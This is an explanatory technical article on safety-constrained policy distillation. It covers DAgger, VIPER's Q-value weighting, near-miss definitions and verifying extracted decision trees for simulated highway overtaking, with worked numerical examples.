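# Safety-constrained policy distillation: weighting near misses and excluding unsafe students

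## Teachers, students, violations and near misses

Policy distillation is a machine learning method for training one decision-making system to copy another's behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the system can meet. The *teacher* is the policy, controller or planner whose actions are copied. The *student* is the policy that learns to copy them, and engineers eventually install it in, for example, a car or a control room. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form, in which the student trains until its action probabilities match the teacher's in each state.

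Ordinary distillation counts every mismatch between student and teacher the same. For a student policy driving a car, changing lane a second late on an empty road counts as much as changing lane into a lorry. Safety-constrained distillation covers the methods that treat these mistakes differently and the tests for whether a student still makes dangerous ones.

### A car on a three-lane road

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) describes a simulated driving task in which one car overtakes others on a three-lane road. Every 0.2 seconds, the driver sees a *state* of eleven numbers: the car's own speed and lane, and, for each lane, the speed of the car ahead, the gap to it and the gap to the car behind. The driver then picks one of five *actions*: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The score grows with the square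 of the speed, and a collision ends the episode.

A *rollout* is one run of a policy, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ drives. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the car first takes action $a$, even if $\pi$ would have chosen a different one, and $\pi$ drives afterwards. The difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state is therefore the change in expected return from taking one instead of the other.

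Safety needs a second account, since a high score can hide a bad accident record. The standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process. As Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, set it out, every step yields a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, and the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

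The cost Q-function, $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected future cost of taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A *cost critic* is a learned estimate of this function. A *violation* is an event that the safety specification forbids. *Safety Modulation* (2025) sets the cost to 1 whenever a violation occurs, so $d$ is the amount of violation the designer will tolerate.

### An average limit is not a ban

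Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, policies that satisfy it can differ widely in how often they fail. Suppose the car incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends less than 20 metres behind another car, with $d = 1$ and no discounting. One policy dips under 20 metres for a single step in every drive. Another keeps its distance in nine drives out of ten and tailgates for ten steps in the tenth. Both have an average cost of 1 and satisfy the constraint, yet the *failure rate*, the share of episodes with at least one violation, is 100 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the whole episode leaves room for a few unsafe actions within it. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) also criticises averaging over starting states and rollouts, and replaces the average with a condition that must hold at every step.

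Discounting loosens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.2 seconds, a collision 40 seconds into the drive counts about 0.13 times as much as one at the start.

Researchers have tightened the constraint in several ways. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the mean cost of each step separately, so careful driving now cannot offset tailgating later. *SB-TRPO* (2025) keeps the expected-cost form but sets $d$ to zero. Since costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if there are no violations. According to that paper, most earlier work uses positive thresholds.

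A designer can also limit the probability of any violation with an ordinary cumulative cost, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. For an episode of $T+1$ steps and a tolerated probability $\delta$, each unsafe state adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to the cost, each safe state subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, the total equals the number of unsafe states minus $\delta$, so the expected number of unsafe states is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of entering any. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a policy that fails very rarely but stays in an unsafe state for a long time when it does can exceed the cost limit even though its failure rate is below $\delta$.

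### Why anyone distils a policy

A good teacher is often too slow to deploy. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a planner that chooses among several driving experts, and distils its choices into a feed-forward network because the planner cannot run at the car's control frequency.

Size and readability are the other common reasons for distilling a policy. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) takes a neural network that reconfigures substations and distils it into a decision tree of at most 100 leaves. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action, and a grid operator can follow it by hand. A tree this small may work here because the teacher's behaviour is less varied than its options. In critical states it used 149 of 219 possible actions, and two of those dominated. In *Explainably Safe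 Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compress a shield for highway driving, a component that blocks unsafe actions as the car is about to take them. For a three-lane road with variable speed, the shield was a lookup table of 232,216 entries, and a single decision tree represented it with 555 nodes. That tree determines which actions are allowed but does not drive the car, so a policy may not compress as well.

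Verification is the reason for distillation most closely related to safety. A solver can sometimes prove a property of a decision tree that it could not prove of a large network. This motivated VIPER, a 2018 algorithm for *policy extraction*, which means distilling a teacher into a simpler form such as a tree. But a student too small to represent the teacher must disagree with it somewhere, and ordinary training does not take into account where.

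### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to train a student is behaviour cloning. The engineer records the teacher's rollouts and trains the student on them by supervised learning, with each state as the input and the teacher's action as the correct answer. *Fidelity*, the share of states in which the student chooses the teacher's action, seems like the natural measure of success.

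The student's own actions determine which states it visits next. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate in the states the *teacher* visits, and let the drive last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result that the student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with an average probability of $\epsilon$ at each, and it may take the car into states the training data never covered, where it can incur the full cost for up to $T$ steps. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$.

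In the overtaking example, a 40-second drive has 200 steps. With a fidelity of 99.9 per cent on the teacher's states, $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 40, so the student could spend 40 of its 200 steps too close to the car ahead even if the teacher never did. The bound is lower for collisions because a collision ends the episode, which limits the total cost to 1. The excess is then at most $T\epsilon$, or 0.2, which still allows one drive in five to end in a crash even at this high fidelity.

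These are worst cases, and later theory has improved the outlook for some students and worsened it for others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic growth comes partly from the choice of training loss. With the logarithmic loss, which penalises the student for giving the teacher's action a low probability, the dependence on the horizon drops to linear for a deterministic teacher when one set of parameters serves every time step. The dependence disappears if the total reward also stays within a fixed range. They tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. However, the main analysis assumes that the class of possible students contains the teacher. A large network imitating another network may come close to meeting this assumption, but a tree with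 100 leaves generally will not. The result is therefore least reassuring for students such as small trees, which engineers most want to verify.

Continuous actions are harder still to imitate, because a student can only approximate a steering angle, not match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which any smooth, deterministic student makes a larger error in execution than on the teacher's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon, even when the system itself damps out disturbances. The result covers students that learn only from recorded demonstrations, without knowing the dynamics. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and in the paper's simulations so did students that commit to short sequences of actions at a time. The overtaking car has five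 discrete actions, so the milder quadratic bound applies to it.

### DAgger: the student drives, the teacher labels

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still lists as a standard method against compounding error. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Record rollouts of the teacher and train a first student on them.
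2. Let the student drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and store the state with the teacher's answer.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain the student on the whole set, and return to step 2.

After a number of rounds the engineer keeps the student that does best on validation data.

In DAgger, the labels always come from the teacher, even when the student drives. The student's actions move the car and so determine which states enter the data set, but they never become training targets. If the student drifts to within 12 metres of a lorry and accelerates, the stored example pairs that state (12 metres away and closing) with the teacher's label, "slow down". The teacher can optionally drive part of the time in early rounds, when the student is still so poor that it mostly visits useless states.

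The gain in theory comes from an exact piece of bookkeeping. Write $\pi^*$ for the teacher, $\hat\pi$ for the student and $J_c$ for expected total cost. Replacing the teacher by the student one step at a time gives

$$J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat\pi,\,t}\Big[ Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,\hat\pi(s)) - Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \Big],$$

where the states are those the *student* reaches at step $t$, and $Q_c^{\pi^*}$ counts the cost over the steps that remain. If no single wrong action costs more than $u$ once the teacher takes the wheel again, and the student errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in its own states, the excess cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. DAgger reaches a bound of this form, up to a constant, after enough rounds. Say the teacher can restore a safe gap within five steps of any mistake. Then $u$ is 5, and the earlier figure of 40 steps shrinks to 1.

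That equation weights each mistake by its actual harm, which is close to zero on an empty road and close to that of a full collision beside another car, whereas the bound counts every mistake as $u$. A student can therefore have a low $\epsilon$ and still make its few errors where they do the most harm. DAgger corrects the *distribution* of training states but does not adjust their *importance*.

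In practice, the correction alone can greatly reduce failures. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game with a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. A human supplied the steering labels, and the student was a simple linear controller. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. An older iterative method still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

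In DAgger, the student has to get into trouble before the teacher can label the trouble, which is harmless in a game but a problem for real vehicles. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) note in *DropoutDAgger* that a student who always drives during data collection may reach an unsafe state. SafeDAgger and related methods address this by letting the teacher take the controls when the student's action looks wrong.

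### The 2019 comparison of who should drive

By the late 2010s researchers were using both arrangements, often without saying why. Czarnecki and colleagues compared them on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, mazes of 20 by 20 cells in which an agent moves in four directions. They varied only which policy chose the agent's moves (the teacher, the student or a random policy), and the same teacher supplied the labels in every case.

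Student-driven distillation recovered the teacher's full return in about a third of the steps that teacher-driven distillation needed, and about a tenth of those that random driving needed. It also matched the teacher better in states the teacher rarely visits. This advantage shrank as the teacher became more random, presumably because a more random teacher visits those states more often. Teacher-driven distillation did better only at agreeing with the teacher along the teacher's own rollouts, which the researchers dismissed as an artificial test. That test is also the easiest to run on a recorded data set, so an engineer who relies on it may pick the worse student.

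The paper also shows that the usual student-driven update is not the gradient of any loss function. With a separate table entry for each state, the update still converges, but it can oscillate forever once the student also trains on the task's reward. In the counterexample, the teacher can distinguish two states that the student cannot, which is an ordinary situation when the student is a small tree. The paper gives a correction term that restores convergence.

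Other experiments used teachers whose preferred action was corrupted in a quarter of states. Students that copied these teachers faithfully levelled off at 2 to 4 points, compared with about 7 for a method that copied only where the teacher's value exceeded the student's. These experiments show that student-driven data speeds up imitation, but none of them counted violations, so they provide little evidence about whether the resulting students are safe.

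### Three readings of "near miss"

If the consequences of mistakes differ so much, training should focus on the states where mistakes are serious. Such a moment is usually called a *near miss*, which is a transition (one step from a state through an action to the next state) in which no violation happened, but one was close or would have been likely under another available action. This definition can be read in three ways, which select different data.

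Distance from the limit is the simplest measure of a near miss. The power-grid project stored only states in which the load on at least one line exceeded 0.85, a threshold deliberately set below the region around 0.9 where the teacher intervenes. The driving equivalent is a gap only slightly above 20 metres. This test needs one measurement and no model of the future, but it is crude. A car that follows another at a steady 22 metres for a minute produces 300 flagged transitions, although little happens. A car closing at 15 metres per second on a slow lorry 60 metres ahead is four seconds from impact, but the test does not flag it.

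A better-founded definition of a near miss considers the actions the driver did not take. Rieder and colleagues define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within a set horizon if the car takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A state is *safe* if every action has a risk below a chosen threshold, *critical* if only some do, and *dangerous* if none do but no violation has occurred yet. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps. Braking now is the only safe choice. A teacher that brakes has produced a near miss in this sense, because another available action would have led to a collision.

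Judging a near miss requires knowing what would have happened. Rieder and colleagues compute the risk from a model of the environment. Without such a model, the engineer needs a cost critic, which can be wrong. The risk also depends on who drives afterwards. Rieder and colleagues assume the safest possible driver, while a critic for the teacher estimates the risk with the teacher driving. Both estimates can understate the danger, because the student will drive the deployed car. Dangerous states pose another problem, because a car that escapes from one may have been lucky, and the teacher's action there is at best the least bad option.

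The remaining reading treats a recorded intervention as the sign of a near miss: the teacher or a human supervisor overrode the student's proposed action, and the log shows when. Such records are easy to collect wherever a supervisor is already present, and they reveal the current student's own weaknesses. But an override is stronger evidence of disagreement than of danger. Menda and colleagues object to the rule that hands over control whenever the two actions differ by more than a fixed amount, because it is too strict far from any hazard and too lax close to one, where a small deviation can be fatal. An override also prevents anyone from learning whether the student's action would have ended in a crash.

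The readings give different results even in ordinary traffic. Suppose the car is in the middle lane with 80 metres of clear road ahead and another car level with it on the left. The teacher holds its lane. The gap ahead is generous and no one intervenes, so the moment doesn't trigger a test of following distance or appear in an intervention log. Yet moving left would cause a collision, and a small student tree that leaves out the left-lane gap could make that move.

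## Extracting a decision tree from a neural network policy, and where safety gets lost

A tree limited to a few dozen tests has to ignore most of the state. Whether it keeps a test on the left-lane gap depends largely on how much the states with an occupied left lane count during training. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proposed the weighting that VIPER uses. VIPER is DAgger with a decision tree as the student, except that the teacher's Q-function also determines how often each state appears in the training data. *MAVIPER* (2022), which is about trees for several agents acting at once, describes VIPER as a popular way to extract decision trees.

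### VIPER line by line

The algorithm takes an environment, a teacher $\pi^*$, the teacher's Q-function, a number of rounds $N$ and a number of rollouts per round $M$. It runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty data set $D$ and let the teacher drive first.
2. Run the current driver for $M$ rollouts and record every state it reaches. From the second round on, the driver is the tree from the round before.
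3. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would take there, and add the pairs to $D$.
4. Draw a new training set $D'$ from $D$, picking each pair with a probability proportional to $\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V$ and $Q$ belong to the teacher.
5. Fit a decision tree to $D'$ and return to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

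For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 rollouts each.

The weight in step 4 is the teacher's expected return in a state minus its expected return after the worst available action there. A state on an empty road has a weight near zero and is almost absent from $D'$, while a state beside a lorry has a large weight.

Step 5 uses CART, a standard tree-fitting procedure from the 1980s. CART searches all features and thresholds for the test that best separates the labels, splits the data there, and repeats the search in each part. When it stops, each leaf outputs the most common label among its training examples. Suppose a leaf of the driving tree holds 100 states, and the teacher speeds up in 95 of them and brakes in 5. Without weights, the leaf outputs "speed up", so it has a fidelity of 95 per cent but gives the wrong action in all five braking states. If each braking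 state has more than 19 times the weight of each other state, the resampled leaf will usually output "brake".

Bastani and colleagues resample the data so they can use CART unchanged. On average, this is equivalent to training on the full data set with a weighted loss, but any one resampled data set can leave out a rare state.

### The loss behind the weight

The weight comes from a more general algorithm in the same paper, Q-DAgger, which works for students other than trees. Ordinary DAgger charges the student one unit for each disagreement with the teacher. Q-DAgger charges for lost return:

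$$\ell(s,\hat\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\hat\pi(s)).$$

The loss is zero if the student $\hat\pi$ picks the teacher's action. Otherwise, it is the return lost by taking the student's action instead of the teacher's. By the same calculation as for DAgger, with rewards in place of costs, these losses add up to exactly the difference in return between teacher and student.

The loss is awkward to minimise directly because it is generally not convex in the student's parameters. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound:

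$$\ell(s,\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)\big]\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(s) \ne \pi^*(s)].$$

The bracket is the VIPER weight, and the indicator is 1 when the student disagrees with the teacher and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because a wrong action can be at most as bad as the worst action. Q-DAgger then replaces the indicator with a convex function that lies above it, such as the hinge loss.

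Let $J$ stand for the negative of the expected return, so that a lower value is better. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the students from the $N$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any single student of the permitted form could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. The last term stays bounded, up to logarithmic factors, as $T$ grows. The number of rounds must be on the order of $\ell_{\max}^2 T^2 \log(1/\delta)$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted loss.

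DAgger's bound has $uT$ times an unweighted error rate where Q-DAgger's has $T\varepsilon_N$. If a drive lasts 200 steps, a student errs in one state out of a thousand, and the worst possible mistake loses 20 points ($u = 20$), DAgger's term is $20 \times 200 \times 0.001 = 4$ points wherever the errors fall. Ignoring the convex replacement, Q-DAgger's term is also 4 points if the errors fall in the most critical states, but only 0.02 points if they fall in states with a weight of 0.1.

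The paper also constructs a problem in which fidelity ranks the worse of two students higher. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 19 cells. The teacher walks eight cells left and drops through a trapdoor to a prize worth 30 points. The cell at the far right holds a prize worth 29.5. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher eight times, then walks past the trapdoor and earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees at each of the nine steps to the other end and earns 29.5. Counting disagreements ranks the student that earns nothing higher, while the Q-DAgger loss ranks the other student higher.

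This theory doesn't cover decision trees. The proof needs a convex loss, and a decision tree's loss is not convex, so Bastani and colleagues describe the tree version as a heuristic. The bound gives a reason for the weighting, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a tree that VIPER produces.

### How much smaller the trees become

The evidence for VIPER is therefore experimental, and on Pong it is strong. The teacher was a deep Q-network that played from screen images and won every point, scoring 21. The student trees used a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and the paddle's speed. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of depth 4 to 16 with both methods and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score.

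| Score reached (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees were 4 to 27 times smaller than DAgger's. The researchers think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes accuracy in critical states. When the ball is far away, several paddle movements work equally well, and a DAgger tree uses nodes to reproduce the teacher's arbitrary choice among them.

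Tree size varied widely between two other tasks. In cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a tree of 3 nodes earned the full 200 points. A method that learns trees by reinforcement learning without a teacher had reached only 104.3 after 200,000 rollouts. In half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 points, slightly below its teacher's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not yet offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

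These tasks make the method look better on safety because return and safety nearly coincide in them. Missing the ball in Pong loses a point, and letting the pole fall in cart-pole forfeits all later reward, so a weight that protects return also protects safety. Even so, formal verification found a failure in one tree that had played a simplified Pong perfectly in testing, and that failure did not occur with its network teacher.

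### Missing an exit and hitting a car

In driving, return also depends on factors unrelated to safety. For example, the teacher might expect a return of 10 in each of two states.

In state A, the car is approaching its exit on a clear road. The worst action makes it miss the exit, and the long detour cuts the return to 2. The weight is $10 - 2 = 8$.

In state B, another car is partly alongside. The worst action is to move towards it, which leads to a crash with probability 0.3. A crash lowers the return by 20 points, so the Q-value of that action is $10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 4$ and the weight is 6.

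Only state B involves danger, yet state A gets a third more weight. If both states are equally common in the data, about 57 per cent of the resampled pairs will come from A and 43 per cent from B. When the tree has one split left and can get only one of the states right, CART will tend to use it to get the exit right. The tree then moves towards the other car whenever state B occurs, and crashes three times in ten.

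VIPER is working correctly here, but the penalty for a crash is too small. A missed exit lowers expected return more than a 30 per cent risk of a 20-point crash does, so a tree that prioritises A gets a higher return.

The obvious remedy is to increase the penalty for a crash. *How to Learn from Risk* (Schmidt, Rietsch et al., 2022) describes the usual method, which is to train the teacher on a shaped reward $\hat r = r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is 1 when a violation occurs and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the engineer chooses. If the teacher never crashes from either state, $V$ stays at 10, the weight of A stays at 8, and the weight of B becomes $6 + 0.3\lambda$. B's weight exceeds A's once $\lambda$ is above about 6.7, and it reaches 36 when $\lambda$ is 100.

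The same penalty adds much less weight when a crash is unlikely. If the bad action in state B led to a crash once in a hundred times, its weight would be $0.2 + 0.01\lambda$, and $\lambda$ would have to reach 780 to match the missed exit. Large penalties also increase the number of rounds in the Q-DAgger theorem, which grows with the square of the largest loss. A tenfold increase in that loss requires a hundred times as many rounds.

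A more practical problem is that $\lambda$ also shapes the teacher. Schmidt and colleagues warn that too low a penalty yields a policy that accepts violations for the sake of reward, while too high a penalty yields one that is too cautious. An overcautious teacher may stay behind a slow lorry for the whole drive, and its student then learns to do the same. Raising $\lambda$ to get heavier weights can therefore produce a worse driver.

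For a fixed teacher, the Q-function of the shaped reward is $Q - \lambda Q_c$, where $Q_c$ is the cost Q-function. An engineer with separate estimates of $Q$ and $Q_c$ can therefore train the teacher with one value of $\lambda$ and weight the student's data with a much larger one.

### A penalty does not make the teacher safe

The same 2022 paper tested how well a crash penalty works on its own. The researchers built six driving scenarios in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The car earned up to 1 point per step for speed and 100 points for reaching its goal, and it lost 100 for a collision or a wrong turn. Other vehicles braked at random and varied their speeds. The researchers used this reward to train policies with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and with their own method, SafeDQN. SafeDQN learns expected reward and expected collisions with separate networks,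 and it raises the penalty on collisions while they exceed a set limit.

On the open highway, PPO crashed in 20 per cent of test episodes despite the 100-point penalty. It crashed in 18 per cent at the roundabout, and DQN crashed in 30 per cent when turning right. SafeDQN had no crashes in five scenarios but crashed in 18 per cent of episodes on the open highway, the scenario most like overtaking. These figures are averages over several training runs, and they are somewhat generous because the researchers considered only policies from the safest tenth of each run.

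A tree that perfectly copied any of these highway drivers would crash just as often. VIPER gives more weight to states where the teacher's choice matters, but it still labels each state with the teacher's action.

This weighting reduces the damage a poor teacher does, but only if the Q-values come from an accurate critic that is separate from the policy. $V(s)$ is by definition the value of following the teacher, so when the teacher picks the worst action in a state, $V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a)$ and the weight is zero. The worst mistakes therefore drop out of the training set. Without a separate critic, this can fail. A deep Q-network chooses the action with the highest estimated Q-value, so when it makes a dangerous choice, the estimate is wrong. The weight is then also wrong, and may be large.

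Schmidt and colleagues tested how well such estimates can predict collisions. They treated an action as high-risk if SafeDQN's collision estimate exceeded a threshold, then checked for a collision at the next step. On the open highway, 86 per cent of collisions followed a high-risk action, but only 21 per cent of high-risk actions led to a collision. Some of the rest may have been dangerous a few steps later, which this test does not count. In the other five scenarios, between 88 and 98 per cent of high-risk actions led to an immediate collision. Weighting states by the highway estimates would use much of the tree's capacity on states that only look dangerous.

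### One weight for every wrong action

VIPER's upper bound can lead to a dangerous tree even when the Q-values are accurate and the penalty for a crash is sensible. The bound treats every mistake in a state as if the student had chosen the worst action there. The table below gives made-up Q-values for two states in the middle lane. In one, another car is alongside on the left; in the other, a car is alongside on the right and a slower one is ahead.

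| State | Hold lane | Move left | Move right | VIPER weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car level on the left | 10 | −10 | 8 | 20 |
| Car level on the right, slow car ahead | 9 | 10 | −15 | 25 |

The teacher holds its lane in the first state and moves left in the second. Suppose the tree has run out of splits and both states land in the same leaf. In the resampled data, "move left" has a weight of 25 and "hold lane" a weight of 20, so the leaf outputs "move left". This is ideal in the second state but drives the car into the neighbouring car in the first.

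The 25 comes from the danger of moving right, but neither state has that label. The choice in that leaf is between holding the lane, which loses one point in the second state, and moving left, which loses 20 in the first.

A cost-sensitive tree avoids this error by using the whole row of Q-values. Each leaf $L$ outputs the action

$$\arg\min_a \sum_{s \in L} \big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

and the fitting procedure scores possible splits by the same sum. Holding the lane costs 1 in total, moving left 20 and moving right 27, so the leaf holds the lane. The sum in this rule is the original Q-DAgger loss, before Bastani and colleagues replaced it with a bound. A tree can work with it because a leaf has only a few actions to compare, and convexity does not come into it.

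Cost-sensitive fitting requires every value in the row to be roughly right, including those for actions the teacher almost never takes, whereas VIPER uses only the value of the teacher's action and the lowest value in the row. Cost-sensitive fitting also doesn't solve the problem of states A and B. If the tree's likely mistakes are missing the exit in A and moving towards the other car in B, the losses are still 8 for the first and 6 for the second.

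Teacher networks trained with policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust action probabilities directly, may provide only those probabilities and no Q-values. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with $\log \pi^*(s,a)$, where $\pi^*(s,a)$ is the teacher's probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. If $V$ is the value of the teacher's most likely action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its most and least likely actions.

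This weight measures how firmly the teacher rejects an action, but it is a poor measure of the harm the action would do. A teacher that brakes behind a lorry with probability 0.9 and speeds up with probability 0.01 gives that state a weight of $\ln 90$, or 4.5. On an empty road, the same teacher may hold its speed with probability 0.99 and brake with probability 0.0001, because it has learned over long training that needless braking loses a little reward. That state gets a weight of 9.2, so the harmless state counts about twice as much as the dangerous one. Raising the crash penalty changes the weights only if it changes the teacher's probabilities.

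The last step of VIPER can also undo careful weighting, because it selects the tree with the highest average return. Suppose one round produces a tree that earns 100 points in every drive and never crashes. Another round produces a faster tree that earns 104 points in 99 out of 100 drives but crashes in the other, scoring −80. VIPER keeps the second tree because it averages 102.2 points.

### A tree that was safer than its teacher

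In *Can you trust your autonomous car?*, Schmidt, Kontes and colleagues (2021) at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS change both the teacher and the extraction with the aim of making the policy safer. They note that hand-written driving rules have to be very conservative to be safe, while neural networks drive more efficiently but are hard to explain and come with no formal guarantee. They train a network with safety distances, extract a decision tree from it with a modified form of imitation learning, and prove the tree safe for a linearised model of the traffic.

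Fraunhofer IIS's *AI framework for autonomous systems* describes SafeVIPER, a method with the same stages that is very probably the one in the study. The agent has to overtake several vehicles, for example on a highway, and find the right moment to change lanes when other cars may be overtaking too.

During training, a constrained Markov decision process makes the network keep a safe distance from other cars. The constraint probably entered the reward as a penalty term, $-\lambda c$. The 2022 paper, which shares three authors with this study, cites the study as an example of reward shaping with a hand-set penalty weight.

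In principle, penalising short distances also helps VIPER give more weight to dangerous states. Crashes are rare, and a penalty on them lowers the Q-values only in proportion to their probability. Moving towards the car in state B leads to a crash three times in ten, but it brings the two cars too close every time. A penalty of 5 points for breaking the safety distance therefore lowers the Q-value of that action from 4 to −1 and raises the state's weight from 6 to 11, which puts it ahead of the missed exit. A penalty on crashes alone would have to be about 17 points to have the same effect. The drawback is that the weight also rises in states where the car is merely following a little too closely.

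In the extraction stage, the tree learns to imitate the network. Fraunhofer IIS mentions three safety extensions to this stage but does not list them. The study calls the result a "safe extraction" and reports that the tree is safer than the network, even though the network was itself trained for safety. The abstract does not give a crash rate for either policy.

That ranking is surprising for a method built on imitation, because a tree that copied the network perfectly would crash exactly as often as the network. By the cost version of the bookkeeping equation, the tree can be safer only if it disagrees with the network in states where the network's action is more dangerous. The extraction must have produced such disagreements, and there are at least two possible explanations.

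One is the averaging in every leaf. Suppose the network brakes in 97 of 100 similar states but speeds up in the other 3 because of some irregularity in what it has learned. If one leaf covers all 100 states, it outputs "brake" for every one of them, which removes the three errors. But the same averaging also removes correct exceptions, such as the 5 braking states in the earlier leaf where the network sped up in the other 95. Simplification alone is therefore no reason to expect a safer driver on balance.

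The other possible explanation is that training deliberately favours safety, by weighting dangerous states more heavily or rejecting trees that crash. VIPER produces a different tree in each round, so a designer who picks the one with the fewest crashes may well find one that is safer than the teacher. The three extensions presumably include a method of this kind. Without knowing what each extension contributed, one can't tell whether the improvement would carry over to another task or a larger tree.

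### The proof for linearised dynamics

The last stage of the pipeline depends on the student being a tree, because a tree's yes-or-no tests and the actions at its leaves translate directly into logical formulas. Fraunhofer IIS describes writing the dynamics of the environment and the definition of an accident as formulas too. A solver then searches for values that satisfy all the formulas, which would describe a situation where an accident happens while the tree is driving. If no such values exist, the agent is safe within this model of the environment.

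A toy version has one other car, which travels ahead at constant speed. Let $g$ be the gap between the cars in metres and $v$ the speed at which it is closing. The tree tests only whether $g < 30$, braking if so and holding speed otherwise. Every 0.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by $0.2v$, and braking at 5 metres per second squared reduces $v$ by 1 metre per second. An accident occurs when $g \le 0$. The controlled car starts at least 30 metres back and closes at no more than 15 metres per second.

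In the worst case, the gap is exactly 30 metres when the tree checks it, so the car holds its speed and the gap falls to 27 metres. The car then brakes at every step, and the gap shrinks by another $0.2 \times (15 + 14 + \dots + 1) = 24$ metres before the closing speed reaches zero, leaving 3 metres. A solver would find no accident, and the proof would cover every permitted starting point, while test drives could cover only some of them.

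The update rules in this example are linear, which keeps the problem manageable for the solver. Real cars don't behave linearly, since tyres slip and braking force varies with speed and load. Schmidt and colleagues also proved their result for linearised dynamics, which replace the true equations of motion with straight-line approximations. They report that the policy avoids all catastrophic events under that model.

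The approximation matters more when the margin is small. If the car in the toy example really brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 29.6 metres to stop closing on the car ahead but has only 27, so they collide. The proof is valid, but it assumes stronger brakes. An engineer could protect against this by proving safety for the weakest brakes the car might have, but the tree would then have to brake earlier.

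A year later, in a 2022 paper, three of the study's four authors acknowledged the limitation. They listed the study among methods that combine safety with interpretability but rely on simplifications for their guarantees, and they criticised hand-set penalty weights because these need careful tuning. Their proposed method, SafeDQN, adjusts the penalty automatically and keeps the collision estimate separate, where an expert can inspect it. However, the driver is again a neural network, and they do not prove that it is safe.

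## Giving near-miss transitions more weight

VIPER weights a state by the return at stake there, which is why a missed exit in state A got more weight than a possible crash in state B. An engineer who cares most about crashes can weight states by expected violations instead. The *near-miss weight* is the factor by which a near miss counts for more than an ordinary sample in training. It will usually apply to few samples. According to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), collisions and near misses are extremely sparse in real driving logs.

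### Margins and intervention logs

The easiest way to find near misses is to set a threshold on the safety margin. The *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is a better margin than distance alone. It is four seconds for the earlier car closing on a slow lorry, and infinite for the one following at a steady 22 metres, because its gap is not shrinking.

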